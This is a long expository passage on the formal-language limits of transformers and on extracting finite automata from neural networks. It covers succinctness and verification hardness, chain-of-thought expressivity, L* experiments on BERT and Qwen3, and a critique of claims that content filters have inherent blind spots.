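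Papers on newer designs differ in their assumptions. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves unconditional bounds for constant-precision models that mix attention with recurrent layers. It compares them with the bounds for a similar model, Olmo Hybrid, one of which depends on an unproven conjecture.

As of 6 December 2026, no proof that TC0 and NC1 differ seems to have appeared. This is worth checking again before relying on a claim that assumes they differ, because complexity theory is changing from week to week. In November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow called it the field's most important result of the year so far, but wrote that it doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional classes.

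### At fixed precision an exact automaton exists

Li and Cotterell proved that logical formulas can fully describe the language model defined by a fixed-precision soft-attention transformer without position encodings, including its probabilities. The truth values of finitely many formulas determine the next-token distribution, so an automaton can store those values as its state. To update Pψ, for example, it only has to keep track of whether ψ has been true yet. The result is a Moore machine that gives the model's exact next-token distribution in every state, though it may have far too many states to be useful.

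If the position encodings repeat, the automaton only needs an additional counter that resets after a fixed number of tokens. The construction is even simpler for a fixed-precision state-space model, because the model's internal state can take only finitely many values and can serve as the automaton's state.

However, fixed precision alone doesn't guarantee that a transformer has an equivalent DFA. Yang and colleagues' paper on hard attention describes a position encoding that marks the middle of the string. It takes only finitely many values, but it lets the transformer check for equal runs of a's and b's on either side of the middle, which no DFA can do. Likewise, an encoding that marked positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would let a transformer recognise Kleene's square numbers. Like these encodings, conventional RoPE doesn't repeat, so the proof that an exact automaton exists doesn't cover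 it for strings of unlimited length.

Whether a transformer has an exact automaton also affects what people can verify about it. A program can convert a masked hard-attention transformer without position encodings into an automaton and check whether the automaton accepts any string. For transformers that average with unlimited precision and have neither masks nor position encodings, Lin and Barcelo report that no algorithm can decide in every case whether the transformer accepts any string.

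### Do trained networks obey the theorems?

The main objection to these results is that theorems about ideal transformers and strings of unlimited length are of little use for predicting what training produces. The proofs omit or simplify features of real models, and training may not find the right weights even if they exist. Repeating sinusoidal encodings, which add waves to the vectors instead of rotating them, have the same theoretical power as repeating RoPE. Yet the best networks that Jerad and colleagues trained with sinusoidal encodings scored only 50% on (aa)* and (ab)*, no better than guessing. A soft-attention transformer with position encodings can compute parity, but training one to do so is extremely difficult. Lin and Barcelo cite the explanation that changing any single symbol changes the parity, whereas for most strings it doesn't change which symbol is in the majority.

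A transformer that provably cannot recognise a language may still succeed at every length anyone is likely to test. Jerad and colleagues trained a transformer without position encodings on (ab)*, which it cannot recognise in theory, using strings of up to 40 symbols. The best result was perfect accuracy on strings of up to 96 symbols.

Length-generalisation experiments train a network on short strings and test it on longer ones. The network should succeed on the longer strings if it has learned the rule, but not if it has merely memorised patterns. Li and Cotterell trained small transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols from 12 languages, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols, with 15 runs per language. On each of the five languages that the theory predicts transformers can recognise, at least one run reached 100% accuracy. On the other seven, the best runs scored between 52.1%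 (parity) and 90%. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, reached 100% on all 12, so the training data contained enough information to learn them.

The 2026 experiments mostly agree with the theory. With one-token windows, networks could learn all six of the languages that the theory allows, up to length 500, as Li and Cotterell had predicted. With repeating RoPE, the best networks did equally well on (aa)* and (ab)*, but none did with any conventional RoPE setting.

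These results are good evidence that the boundaries are real for small transformers trained from scratch, but weaker evidence that rounding explains them. Li and Cotterell point out that the strings in the 2025 experiments were never long enough for attention weights to round to zero, so rounding can't be why the networks failed. Training seems to favour solutions within the class for some other reason.

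A rival account is based on the counting logic. Lin and Barcelo report theoretical and experimental support for the idea that transformers generalise to longer strings on the languages this logic can define. Those languages should include (ab)*, which the classifiers without position encodings or local windows failed to learn. The results may conflict because the tests differed. In the experiments on the counting account, networks predicted the next symbol, and generating (ab)* is much easier than classifying it.

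There is little evidence from ordinary text. Li and Cotterell trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Giving half the heads a one-token window lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 11.5 to 69.7 points, depending on the position encoding. They describe this as a sanity check, and it doesn't show which languages a large pretrained model can recognise. For such a model, the theorems are most useful for predicting where an automaton learned from short strings might fail. An automaton that alternates between states, as the one for (ab)* does, should be tested on strings several times longer than those used to build it.

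## When an exact model exists and how large it must be

If a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, an exact finite model of it always exists, because a table could list the next-token distribution for every possible context (the text the model reads). If the context holds at most 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the table needs 50,000^1,000, or about 10^4,699, entries for full contexts. Shorter contexts add only 0.002% more.

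This table is also an automaton. Its states are the contexts, and reading a token appends it to the context and, if the context is already full, drops the oldest token. Merging contexts that give the same outputs after every continuation may make the automaton much smaller.

Nobody could store the table, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But its entries are far from independent, because the network's weights determine all of them. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 2 gigabytes, so it is an exact and far shorter description of the table. It is harder to tell whether a short description exists that people can also inspect.

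### One rule per context

For greedy decoding, the table can be written as a list of rules. Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, writes one rule for each context, which appends the most probable next token. The rules contain no variables, so each applies to a single exact text, unlike a rule such as "after any text ending in 'Dear', write 'Sir'", which covers a vast number of contexts. Buono acknowledges that the rules amount to a lookup table.

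This construction is correct, but Buono draws much wider conclusions from it. The paper's main theorem, which resembles Gödel's incompleteness theorems, is that no finite, consistent rule system that can express arithmetic can derive every true proposition about its own limits. Buono applies this to firewalls, virus scanners and content filters, and concludes that they have blind spots they can't identify, that adding rules only creates new blind spots, and that attackers could exploit them.

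These conclusions don't follow, because neither a lookup table nor a list of virus signatures can express arithmetic. Buono concedes that real language models probably fail this condition, and turns to systems that combine a model with a verifier, such as the proof checker for the language Lean. But Gödel's theorem already applies to a proof checker that can express arithmetic, whatever program writes the proofs, so the result shows nothing about the language model.

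A system that can't derive a proposition can still judge inputs correctly. The two-state automaton for "an even number of 1s" can't derive anything about itself, yet it classifies every string correctly. A filter that blocks every message not on an approved list has no rule for most attacks, but it still blocks them.

Buono's proof relies on the false claim that a program can always decide, by enumerating all the derivations, whether a finite rule system derives a given proposition. Enumeration eventually confirms every derivable proposition, but it may run forever on the others. For consistent systems that include enough arithmetic, no program can decide derivability in every case.

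### Counting with a small transformer

Formalisms differ in succinctness, which is how short an exact description they allow. Checking the tenth symbol from the end, for instance, takes one test in a decision tree but 1,024 states in a DFA. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, proved that the gap between transformers and automata can be doubly exponential. An automaton may need at least 2^(2^n) states to match a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with n. For n = 10, that is about 10^308 states.

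Their introductory example is a four-bit counter. The transformer accepts strings like this one, shown with spaces for readability:

0000 b # 0001 a # 0010 b # 0011 c # … # 1111 a #

Each block consists of a four-bit number, a letter and a # sign. The numbers must run from 0 to 15, and each pair of consecutive letters must be ab, ba, bc or cb.

To check the numbers, the transformer first collects at each # the four bits before it. Each # then attends to the nearest earlier # and compares the two numbers. The later number is one higher if some bit has changed from 0 to 1, all bits to its right have changed from 1 to 0, and all bits to its left are the same, as when 0111 becomes 1000. Another attention step compares each letter with the previous letter. Finally, the transformer checks that the first number is 0000 and the last is 1111.

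Every accepted string has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. An automaton for this language needs at least 97 states, because one with fewer would visit some state twice while reading an accepted string. Cutting out the part between the two visits would give a shorter string that the automaton also accepts, but the language contains no shorter string. With 20 bits instead of four, the accepted strings have more than 23 million symbols, so the automaton needs more than 23 million states. The size of the formula that compares two numbers grows only roughly as the square of the number of bits.

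This accounts for one exponential. To get the other, Bergsträßer and colleagues let the counter restart at 0000 after 1111, so that every 16 blocks form a row of 16 cells. The four-bit number serves as a column address. The attention score is highest when all four bits match, so attention can select the most recent block with the same address, which is the cell directly above the current one. The transformer can therefore compare each row with the one before it.

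In the general proof, the rows record the steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The machine counts from 0 to the largest number that fits in a row. In a simplified version, each cell holds one bit and a carry mark for the addition, and each row must equal the previous row plus one. With four-bit addresses, a row holds a 16-bit number, and counting through all its values takes 65,536 rows, or about 6 million symbols. Each additional address bit squares the number of rows. Ten-bit addresses require about 10^308 rows, and the automaton needs more states than that.

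The transformer needs so little because it can look back at the previous row in the text. An automaton reads the text once, so its state has to contain everything it will need from that row. With ten-bit addresses this is about 1,024 bits, which fit into 128 bytes of memory, but a diagram needs a separate state for each of the 2^1,024 possible combinations. This suggests that the number of states is a poor measure of whether a computer can handle an automaton, since a short program that stores the state as bits may be manageable even when the diagram is too large to draw.

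### How hard it is to check such a transformer

Bergsträßer and colleagues also proved matching upper bounds. Every hard-attention transformer of the kind they studied, with masks but no other position information, has an equivalent LTL formula that is at most exponentially larger and an equivalent automaton that is at most doubly exponentially larger. The earlier conversion to LTL by Yang and colleagues could produce a doubly exponential formula. The new bound on formula size is lower because hard attention copies vectors, which keeps the numbers in the computation short.

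The abstract presents the result as being about fixed-precision transformers, but the paper's lower bounds are for hard attention, and the paper leaves open how succinct fixed-precision soft attention is. The counter construction doesn't apply directly to soft attention because it relies on finding the nearest earlier #, which soft attention can't do at fixed precision without position encodings.

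The lower bounds also concern the worst case. GPT-2's number task needed only five states. The theorem rules out a method that converts every small transformer into a small automaton. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that the evidence on whether training finds such succinct transformers is mixed.

The same construction makes verification hard. The emptiness problem is to decide whether a transformer accepts any string. Many safety questions have this form, such as whether a payment precedes approval in any conversation. The equivalence problem is to decide whether two transformers accept the same strings. Both problems take polynomial time for DFAs, but Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that they are EXPSPACE-complete for hard-attention transformers. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows at most exponentially with the size of the input, and a complete problem is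 at least as hard as any other in the class.

The proof for emptiness starts from a puzzle, known to be EXPSPACE-complete, about laying square tiles with matching edges in a grid of width 2^n. A small transformer can accept exactly the strings that encode a correct tiling, so a fast way to decide whether a transformer accepts any string would also be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

A theorem from the 1960s shows that some problems in EXPSPACE need exponential memory, so no efficient algorithm for emptiness or equivalence exists. This doesn't depend on any conjecture. The paper also states that an algorithm would need doubly exponential time, but that claim rests on unproven assumptions about how time and memory relate.

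None of this relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true or false values for n variables that satisfy a list of simple conditions, and the hypothesis held that every algorithm for it takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm is faster than that but gives nothing new for some other hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem.

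The refutation does matter if one only asks about strings up to a fixed length, as one might for a real model. This problem is much easier than the unbounded version, because checking a proposed string takes just one run of the network. One can still build a transformer that accepts exactly the solutions of a given 3-SAT problem. Before October, this would have been a reason to expect that finding an accepted string takes 2^(cn) steps. The refutation removed that reason, although the problem may still be hard.

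### Neural networks as decision trees

Some networks also have an exact decision tree. A ReLU unit, a common component of neural networks, outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, starts the tree by testing whether each first-layer unit's weighted sum of the inputs is positive. Each path through these tests fixes which units are on, so the layer acts as a linear function on that path. The tests for the next layer therefore also use weighted sums of the original inputs. Each path ends at a leaf with a linear function that gives the network's output. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has such a tree.

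Aytekin's small example is a network trained to compute x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. It has four units, which use a variant of ReLU, so the full tree has 2^4 = 16 leaves. Many of these are impossible to reach. For instance, if x is below −1.16, there is no point in testing whether it is below 0.32. Removing such tests leaves five cases:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| x below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
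| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| x above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This abstraction is close to ideal because it is exact, fits in five lines, and reveals errors that might not show up in a test of average accuracy. For example, the network gives about −0.2 for the square of 0.11, and the function it computes isn't symmetric around zero. Outside the training range, the function continues in a straight line, so the network gives about 32 for the square of 10.

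The number of leaves can double with every unit. Aytekin points out that a first layer of 64 units already gives 2^64 branches, or about 18 billion billion. Removing impossible branches helps if there are few inputs. With two inputs, 64 units divide the plane into at most 2,081 regions, but with 64 inputs all 2^64 combinations can occur. The first such layer in the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 units, each with 768 inputs. Even if the tree were small, a test on a weighted sum of that many numbers would be hard to interpret.

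The construction doesn't work for transformers. Soft attention uses an exponential function to compute weights from the input, then multiplies other parts of the input by those weights, so the result isn't linear even when the set of active units is fixed. Aytekin's derivation doesn't cover attention, although Aytekin claims it covers any neural network.

GPT-2's activation function is also a smooth curve, rather than two straight pieces like ReLU. Aytekin treats a smooth curve as infinitely many straight pieces, so a single unit has infinitely many branches, and concedes that this might not be useful. Aytekin also merges normalisation layers into the neighbouring linear layers. This works if the scaling is constant after training, but transformers rescale each vector according to its own values.

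A finite tree for a language model exists because the model's input is a finite list of tokens. The tree can branch on the first token, then the second, and so on, but this makes it equivalent to the lookup table, with 10^4,699 leaves.

### When the model reads its own output

In the cases so far, the network reads a text and gives one answer. Language models usually write many tokens, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps because a single pass has a fixed number of layers, and each additional token allows another pass that builds on the results of earlier ones.

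A single pass probably can't solve the five-cups problem at every length, but the model can write down the arrangement of the cups after each move. Each step then requires only the last arrangement and the next move. The same method works for any DFA if the model writes down the current state after each symbol.

Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that the gain from chain of thought depends on the number of steps. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), they also proved that transformers with a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those that a computer can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes how a transformer with a chain of unlimited length can simulate any Turing machine by storing the machine's state and tape in the tokens it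 generates.

| Steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can recognise |
|---|---|
| About log n | Only languages that a computer can recognise with memory proportional to log n, a class relatively close to TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Every regular language, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages, which need memory proportional to n |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the languages in P |
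| Unlimited | Every language that a Turing machine can recognise |

These results don't apply to every transformer. Suppose a Moore machine gives a model's exact next-token distribution, as is possible for fixed-precision soft attention without position encodings. The machine's state at the end of the prompt determines the probabilities of everything the model goes on to write, including its final answer. However long the chain of thought is, the answer can depend on the prompt only through that state. The machine therefore remains exact, and chain of thought doesn't add to the languages the model can recognise. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this limit by letting the number of bits per value grow with the logarithm of the input length.

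A bounded context has a similar effect. Under greedy decoding, a model that sees only its last 1,000 tokens must eventually start to repeat itself, as Kleene's machine does when it receives no input for long enough. To compute without limit, the model needs memory outside the context.

### A universal computer from 2,027 rules

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) provides such memory by slightly changing how text is generated. Normally, the network reads the most recent tokens. In this version, it reads a window at the beginning of the text and adds its output at the end. The window then moves forward by one symbol. The text between the window and the end works like a queue that can be as long as necessary.

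This makes the model equivalent to a Lag system, a rule system that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. If a Lag system has the rule "ab → c" and the text is "abba", it adds c to the end and deletes the first a, which gives "bbac". Schuurmans and colleagues proved that rules that read just two symbols can simulate any Turing machine. In their simulation, each symbol in the text combines a symbol from the machine's tape, the machine's state if its read-write head is at that place, and a marker that helps to move the head. Some rules write two symbols instead of one, so that the text can grow.

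The simulation is slow because the queue moves in only one direction. Shifting the head one place to the right takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the text's length, about a million for a text of 100 symbols.

A universal Turing machine can run any program given to it as input. Schuurmans and colleagues translated one with 15 states and two symbols into a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Using a single system prompt and greedy decoding, they tested Google's model gemini-1.5-pro-001 on every rule, and it applied all of them correctly. If the model continued to do so at every step, and the Lag system's queue could grow without limit, it could carry out any computation.

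That is a demanding condition. Checking each rule is different from running a long program, where a single mistake can ruin the result. Thinking Machines Lab found that even greedy decoding on a shared server can give different answers to the same prompt.

In this setup, the list of 2,027 rules is a short, exact description of what the model does at each step. But no finite automaton can predict in every case what the whole system will eventually do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether the computation will stop. An automaton that accepted exactly the inputs on which the system stops would be such an algorithm. For the same reason, no general method can decide whether the system will ever write a particular symbol, which matters for policies about what a model may output. If the number of steps is limited, one can find out by running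 the system.

### How long real models stay on track

In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) tested how well DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 simulate Turing machines. They generated 116 random machines with two, four or eight states that stop after 8 to 128 steps. The prompt explained how to carry out a step in seven stages and told the model to describe each stage. A program checked the tape after every step and ended the run at the first mistake.

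All the models got much worse after about 20 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its accuracy stayed below 25% from step 60 onwards. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 completed any 128-step runs. Gemini's runs with the full conversation history cost $1.71 each on average.

Because a run ends at the first mistake, Lima and colleagues' 25% accuracy at step 60 is the share of sufficiently long runs in which all of the first 60 steps were correct. They interpret it as the chance that the model gets a single step right. A model that got each step right 97.7% of the time, with independent errors, would score 25% at step 60 and about 5% at step 128. The models are therefore much better at individual steps than 25%, but still far from reliable enough for the million steps that one head movement can take in Schuurmans and colleagues' construction. A model would have an even chance of completing those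 steps only if it averaged no more than about one mistake in 1.4 million steps.

The experiment doesn't establish a limit for language models in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from June 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. The models also worked without tools. A model that can run code could write a short simulator and avoid the problem.

The effect of the conversation history may matter more than the scores to someone building an abstraction. Lima and colleagues ran each machine both with the full history and with only the instructions and the current tape. The models were more accurate with the full history, even though the current tape contains everything needed for the next step, perhaps because they could follow their own earlier explanations. An abstraction whose only state is the simulated machine's tape would therefore describe what the models were supposed to do, but it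 couldn't predict when they would go wrong.

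## Learning an automaton by querying the model

A language model's behaviour on a narrow task may fit into an automaton with a few states, even if an exact automaton for the whole model may be too large to draw. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) describes an algorithm called L* that can find such a small automaton without looking inside the model. It uses membership queries, which check whether the model accepts a given string, and equivalence queries, which check whether a proposed automaton matches the model. If the two don't match, the equivalence query returns a counterexample, which is a string they classify differently. Membership queries only require running the model, but equivalence queries are harder to answer.

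### The algorithm on a three-state language

L* can learn, for example, the language (ab)* over the symbols a and b, which contains the empty string, ab, abab and so on. The algorithm keeps the answers to its membership queries in an observation table, with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. A cell is 1 if the language contains the prefix followed by the suffix, and 0 if it doesn't. Some prefixes, called state prefixes, stand for the states found so far. The table also has a row for each state prefix extended by one symbol, and these rows show where the transitions lead.

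At the start, the empty string is the only state prefix and the only suffix. Its row is 1, because the language contains the empty string. Its extensions, a and b, both have the row 0. No state prefix has this row yet, so the transitions on a and b have no target state, and L* adds a to the state prefixes. It then queries the new extensions, aa (0) and ab (1). Every extension now has the same row as some state prefix, so the table is closed.

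A closed table gives an automaton with one state for each different row. Here it has an accepting start state and a rejecting state. Both a and b lead from the start state to the rejecting state. From there, b leads back to the start state and a leaves the state unchanged. This automaton wrongly accepts bb, so suppose the equivalence query returns bb as the counterexample.

L* adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the state prefixes, which in this case means b and bb. The prefixes a and b now have the same row, 0, but adding another b to each gives ab, which is in the language, and bb, which isn't. The table is therefore inconsistent: if a and b shared a state, that state would need two different transitions on b. L* repairs this by adding b as a second suffix:

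| Prefix | Prefix alone | Prefix followed by b | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | Start |
| a | 0 | 1 | Needs a b |
| b | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| bb | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| aa | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| ab | 1 | 0 | Start |
| ba | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| bba | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| bbb | 0 | 0 | Dead |

The first four rows belong to state prefixes and the rest to extensions. The table now has three different rows, and the automaton built from them is correct. The whole run takes 14 different membership queries and two equivalence queries.

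*A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* gives a computer-checked proof that, if the language is regular and every counterexample is genuine, L* stops and its automaton is never larger than the smallest correct one. But the automaton is only certain to be correct if the equivalence query never misses a difference. The paper's example, the language of strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, used 500 random strings of ten symbols for each equivalence query. L* found the correct four-state automaton, but the random tests alone couldn't have proved it correct.

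### Searching for counterexamples

An equivalence query covers infinitely many strings, and a network can classify only one at a time. Bergsträßer and colleagues' result on equivalence rules out an efficient exact method for hard-attention transformers. Practical versions of L* therefore search for a counterexample and accept the automaton if they don't find one.

The simplest search draws random strings. In *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) set the sample size for the i-th equivalence query at (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), where ε is the rate of disagreement they will tolerate and δ is the risk they accept of missing a higher one. With both at 0.001, the first query takes about 7,600 samples, and each later query takes about 700 more than the one before. The guarantee covers only the distribution the samples come from.

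Another option is breadth-first search, which tries all strings in order of length. It finds the shortest counterexample, but an alphabet of 13 symbols already has 4.8 million strings of length six. Conformance testing, a technique from software engineering, uses the proposed automaton to choose the strings. It might lead the model to each supposed state and then try suffixes that should distinguish that state from the others. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues used such tests in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*. One form of conformance testing, the W-method, finds every difference if the user knows an upper bound on the number of states the model needs. Users rarely know such a bound for a neural network, and the number of tests grows exponentially with the gap between the bound and the size of the proposed automaton.

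*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses the network's hidden states to guide the search. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a vector, its hidden state, after each symbol. Weiss and colleagues divide the space of these vectors into regions and treat each region as a state of a second automaton. They start with a single region and explore this second automaton alongside the one L* has proposed.

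Suppose two strings end in the same region but in different states of the proposed automaton. That automaton has no redundant states, so there is some suffix that makes it classify the two strings differently. The program adds this suffix to both strings and runs them through the network. If the network classifies either extended string differently from the proposed automaton, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the region contains vectors that behave differently, and the program splits it. Every counterexample is genuine, because the network has classified it. But even if the two automata agree, the network may still differ from both.

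The method did well on balanced brackets mixed with letters, a language that isn't regular. Within 400 seconds, L* learned automata that handled brackets nested up to eight deep in both networks tested, and these agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. With random sampling, the automata handled depth two for one network and depth three for the other, with agreement of 87.12% and 94.19%. The sampler drew its strings uniformly, though, and one that built mostly balanced strings would probably have done better.

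Weiss and colleagues also found errors that ordinary tests had missed. A network trained to recognise simple email addresses had correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search showed within seconds that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample beyond one Weiss and colleagues had supplied.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

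A transformer doesn't carry a hidden state from one symbol to the next, so it isn't obvious what to divide into regions. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, therefore trained a recurrent network to match both the transformer's answers and the vector from which the transformer computes them. They then applied Weiss and colleagues' method to the recurrent network.

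They tested this on BERT, a transformer that reads a whole string and classifies it, trained on 16 regular languages. On eight of them, including (aa)*, the transformer was 100% accurate and the extracted DFA agreed with it on every test string. On another three, the transformer was 92% to 98% accurate and agreement was 95% to 99%. On the remaining five, the transformer did little better than guessing, and agreement on four of these was 69% to 76%.

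The fifth was parity, where the DFA agreed with the transformer 99.63% of the time. This is odd, because the recurrent network the DFA came from agreed with the transformer only 49.94% of the time. The transformer may have given nearly every string the same answer, which a tiny automaton can reproduce, but that doesn't explain why the DFA matched it so much better than the recurrent network did.

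Adriaensen and Maene (2024) argue in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* that the recurrent network is unnecessary. After any prefix, a transformer computes a vector that directly determines its output, and this vector can serve as the hidden state. Their version of L* fills the table with outputs instead of 0s and 1s, so it learns a Moore machine. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) had earlier done something similar for next-token probabilities, allowing for small differences, in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*.

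Adriaensen and Maene trained one-layer transformers to predict the state of a regular language's smallest automaton, using strings of 32 symbols. They trained three transformers on each of seven languages. L* recovered exactly the right automaton in 19 of the 21 runs, taking at most 0.3 seconds each time. The other two runs reached the 30-second time limit and returned a large automaton. One was on a transformer that had failed to learn "starts with a 1", and the other was on a transformer trained on parity.

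None of the transformers had really learned parity, yet two of the three runs on parity extracted the correct automaton. These transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and the search for counterexamples had probably looked only at shorter strings. At the end of 100-symbol strings, the extracted automata agreed with the transformers only about half the time. Extracting the expected automaton therefore doesn't establish that the network has learned the language, and the result still needs testing on much longer strings.

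The method can also reveal that a network has learned something simpler than intended. Adriaensen and Maene trained some transformers only on strings from the target language. For the language of strings containing only 1s, the extracted machine had no state for strings with a 0, because the training data contained none. The machine matched the transformer on every test string, but the transformer scored 0% on the final positions of those strings.

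### What a time-out tells the user

L* still produces useful results when it runs out of time with a large automaton. It assigns two prefixes to different states only if the network gives different answers when the same suffix is added to each, and the table records both answers. An unfinished automaton with 134 states therefore proves that no automaton with fewer states can agree with the network on every string. The counterexamples are also strings on which the network and an automaton built by L* actually disagree, and some may be inputs on which the network makes a mistake.

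But the unfinished automaton is usually a poor description. For the email network, L* proposed a 134-state automaton after 178 seconds, and it was hardly better than guessing on the training strings. We also can't tell from the time-out whether another thousand states would have completed the automaton or whether no finite one exists. A small automaton could still be right 99% of the time, since L* adds a state for every difference it finds, however rare.

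The lower bound depends on repeatable answers. If a busy server changes one answer, L* may create a state for a difference that doesn't exist. It seems sensible to repeat the queries that separate the states before drawing conclusions from the number of states.

It also matters which network L* queries. Zhang and colleagues extracted an automaton with around 30 states from a transformer trained to recognise binary numbers divisible by three, a task that needs only three states. They take this as evidence that transformers memorise sequences instead of learning the rule. But L* had queried the recurrent network trained to imitate the transformer, and the two networks agreed on only 65% of the strings, so the extra states may come from the imitation.

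Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) suggest a way to notice such cases earlier. They compared L* with KV, another learning algorithm that produces the same final automaton if the tests find all counterexamples. KV needs about one round of learning per state, so the user can watch the automaton grow and stop if the network doesn't seem to be regular. L* usually needs fewer rounds and depends less on the tests.

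### Number formats in GPT-2 and Qwen3

Iturbide and colleagues' study of numbers is the most detailed application to pretrained language models. A breadth-first search through the strings the model can produce, multiplying the next-token probabilities along the way, gives the probability of any property of short outputs, so they could answer some questions without an automaton.

In Iturbide and colleagues' GPT-2 example with k = 200, the dead ends, where no allowed token remains, are "0.0" and "0.6" to "0.9". These dead ends have a combined probability of 0.434. The researchers also tested a generation procedure that goes back one symbol from each dead end and permanently blocks the step that led there. With k = 310, the probability of reaching a dead end fell towards zero as they repeated the procedure. In the same setting, the probability of generating a number below 0.2 was about 0.18.

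The search for Qwen3-4B at its default settings covered outputs of up to four symbols. When asked for a number between −1 and 1, the model gave a correct answer with probability of about 0.5, though longer correct answers could raise this figure. When asked for a positive integer, it gave one with probability 0.78 and wrote a number with a decimal point with probability 0.22.

They then used L* to learn which numbers four Qwen3 models could write when asked for a real number between 0 and 1 in scientific notation. The alphabet had 13 symbols: the ten digits, the minus sign, the decimal point and "e". They imposed a number format defined by a nine-state DFA, which accepts ordinary decimals and numbers such as 2.176e1. Each equivalence query tested random strings, with ε and δ set to 0.001. Half the strings were drawn from all strings over the alphabet and half from the number format, because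 strings of random symbols were hardly ever valid numbers. They stopped a run if the automaton grew beyond nine states or the run reached 500 seconds.

The table gives the number of states, the running time and whether the automaton passed the sampled test, at temperature 1 without top-p:

| Top-k | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-2507 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | >9, 14.3 s, no | >9, 15.5 s, no | >9, 174.8 s, no | >9, 150.8 s, no |
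| 2,000 | >9, 18.6 s, no | >9, 26.5 s, no | 8, 500 s, no | >9, 120.9 s, no |
| 80,000 | >9, 24.2 s, no | >9, 28.1 s, no | >9, 150.4 s, no | 7, 294.4 s, yes |
| 140,000 | >9, 131.5 s, no | 8, 48.2 s, yes | 7, 308.3 s, yes | 8, 252.8 s, yes |
| No limit | 8, 42.7 s, yes | 8, 39.5 s, yes | 7, 301.3 s, yes | 8, 243.6 s, yes |

The failures are the more conclusive results. If the automaton has more than nine states, the set of numbers the model can write is neither the set allowed by the imposed format nor the set the prompt asked for, because nine states are enough for either. Showing this for Qwen3-4B with k = 20 took 14 seconds.

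Iturbide and colleagues then did an exact check and found that all the automata that had passed were wrong. Each accepted some strings outside the number format, which the model could never have produced under that constraint. They repeated one run, for Qwen3-4B-2507 with no limit, with ε and δ set to 0.0001. It took 418.8 seconds instead of 39.5 and found a nine-state automaton, which they verified to be exact. Without top-k or top-p, every token keeps some probability, so the model can write every string in the format. The nine states therefore describe only the format that Iturbide and colleagues had imposed, so the run is a good test of the learning method, but we learn very little about Qwen3 from it.

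The default temperature and top-p caused a different problem. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, L* returned an automaton that rejects everything. This automaton passed the test because the model could write fewer than 100 different numbers, and random sampling practically never hit one of them, as in the password example from the first section.

Iturbide and colleagues therefore switched to learning the set of all strings that begin a possible output, which gives L* more accepted strings to find. At default settings, three of the models now yielded four-state automata, in 16 to 20 seconds for Qwen3-4B-2507 and 103 to 110 seconds for the two larger models. Qwen3-4B yielded a seven-state automaton for every value of k except 20, where the run timed out.

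Even these automata seem too small. In 3,000 generations, Qwen3-4B-2507 produced only 1.23e-1. If that is its only possible output, an exact automaton needs nine states, one for each of the string's eight prefixes (including the empty string and the whole string) and one for all other strings. The four-state automaton passed the test because random strings rarely begin with "1.23". Testing variations of the model's outputs would probably have exposed the error.

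### Nested structure

A DFA can track nested brackets only up to a fixed depth. In Weiss and colleagues' bracket experiment, most new counterexamples extended the automaton by one level of nesting. A tree automaton avoids this limit by reading a tree instead of a string. It starts at the leaves and gives each node a state that depends on the node's symbol and its children's states.

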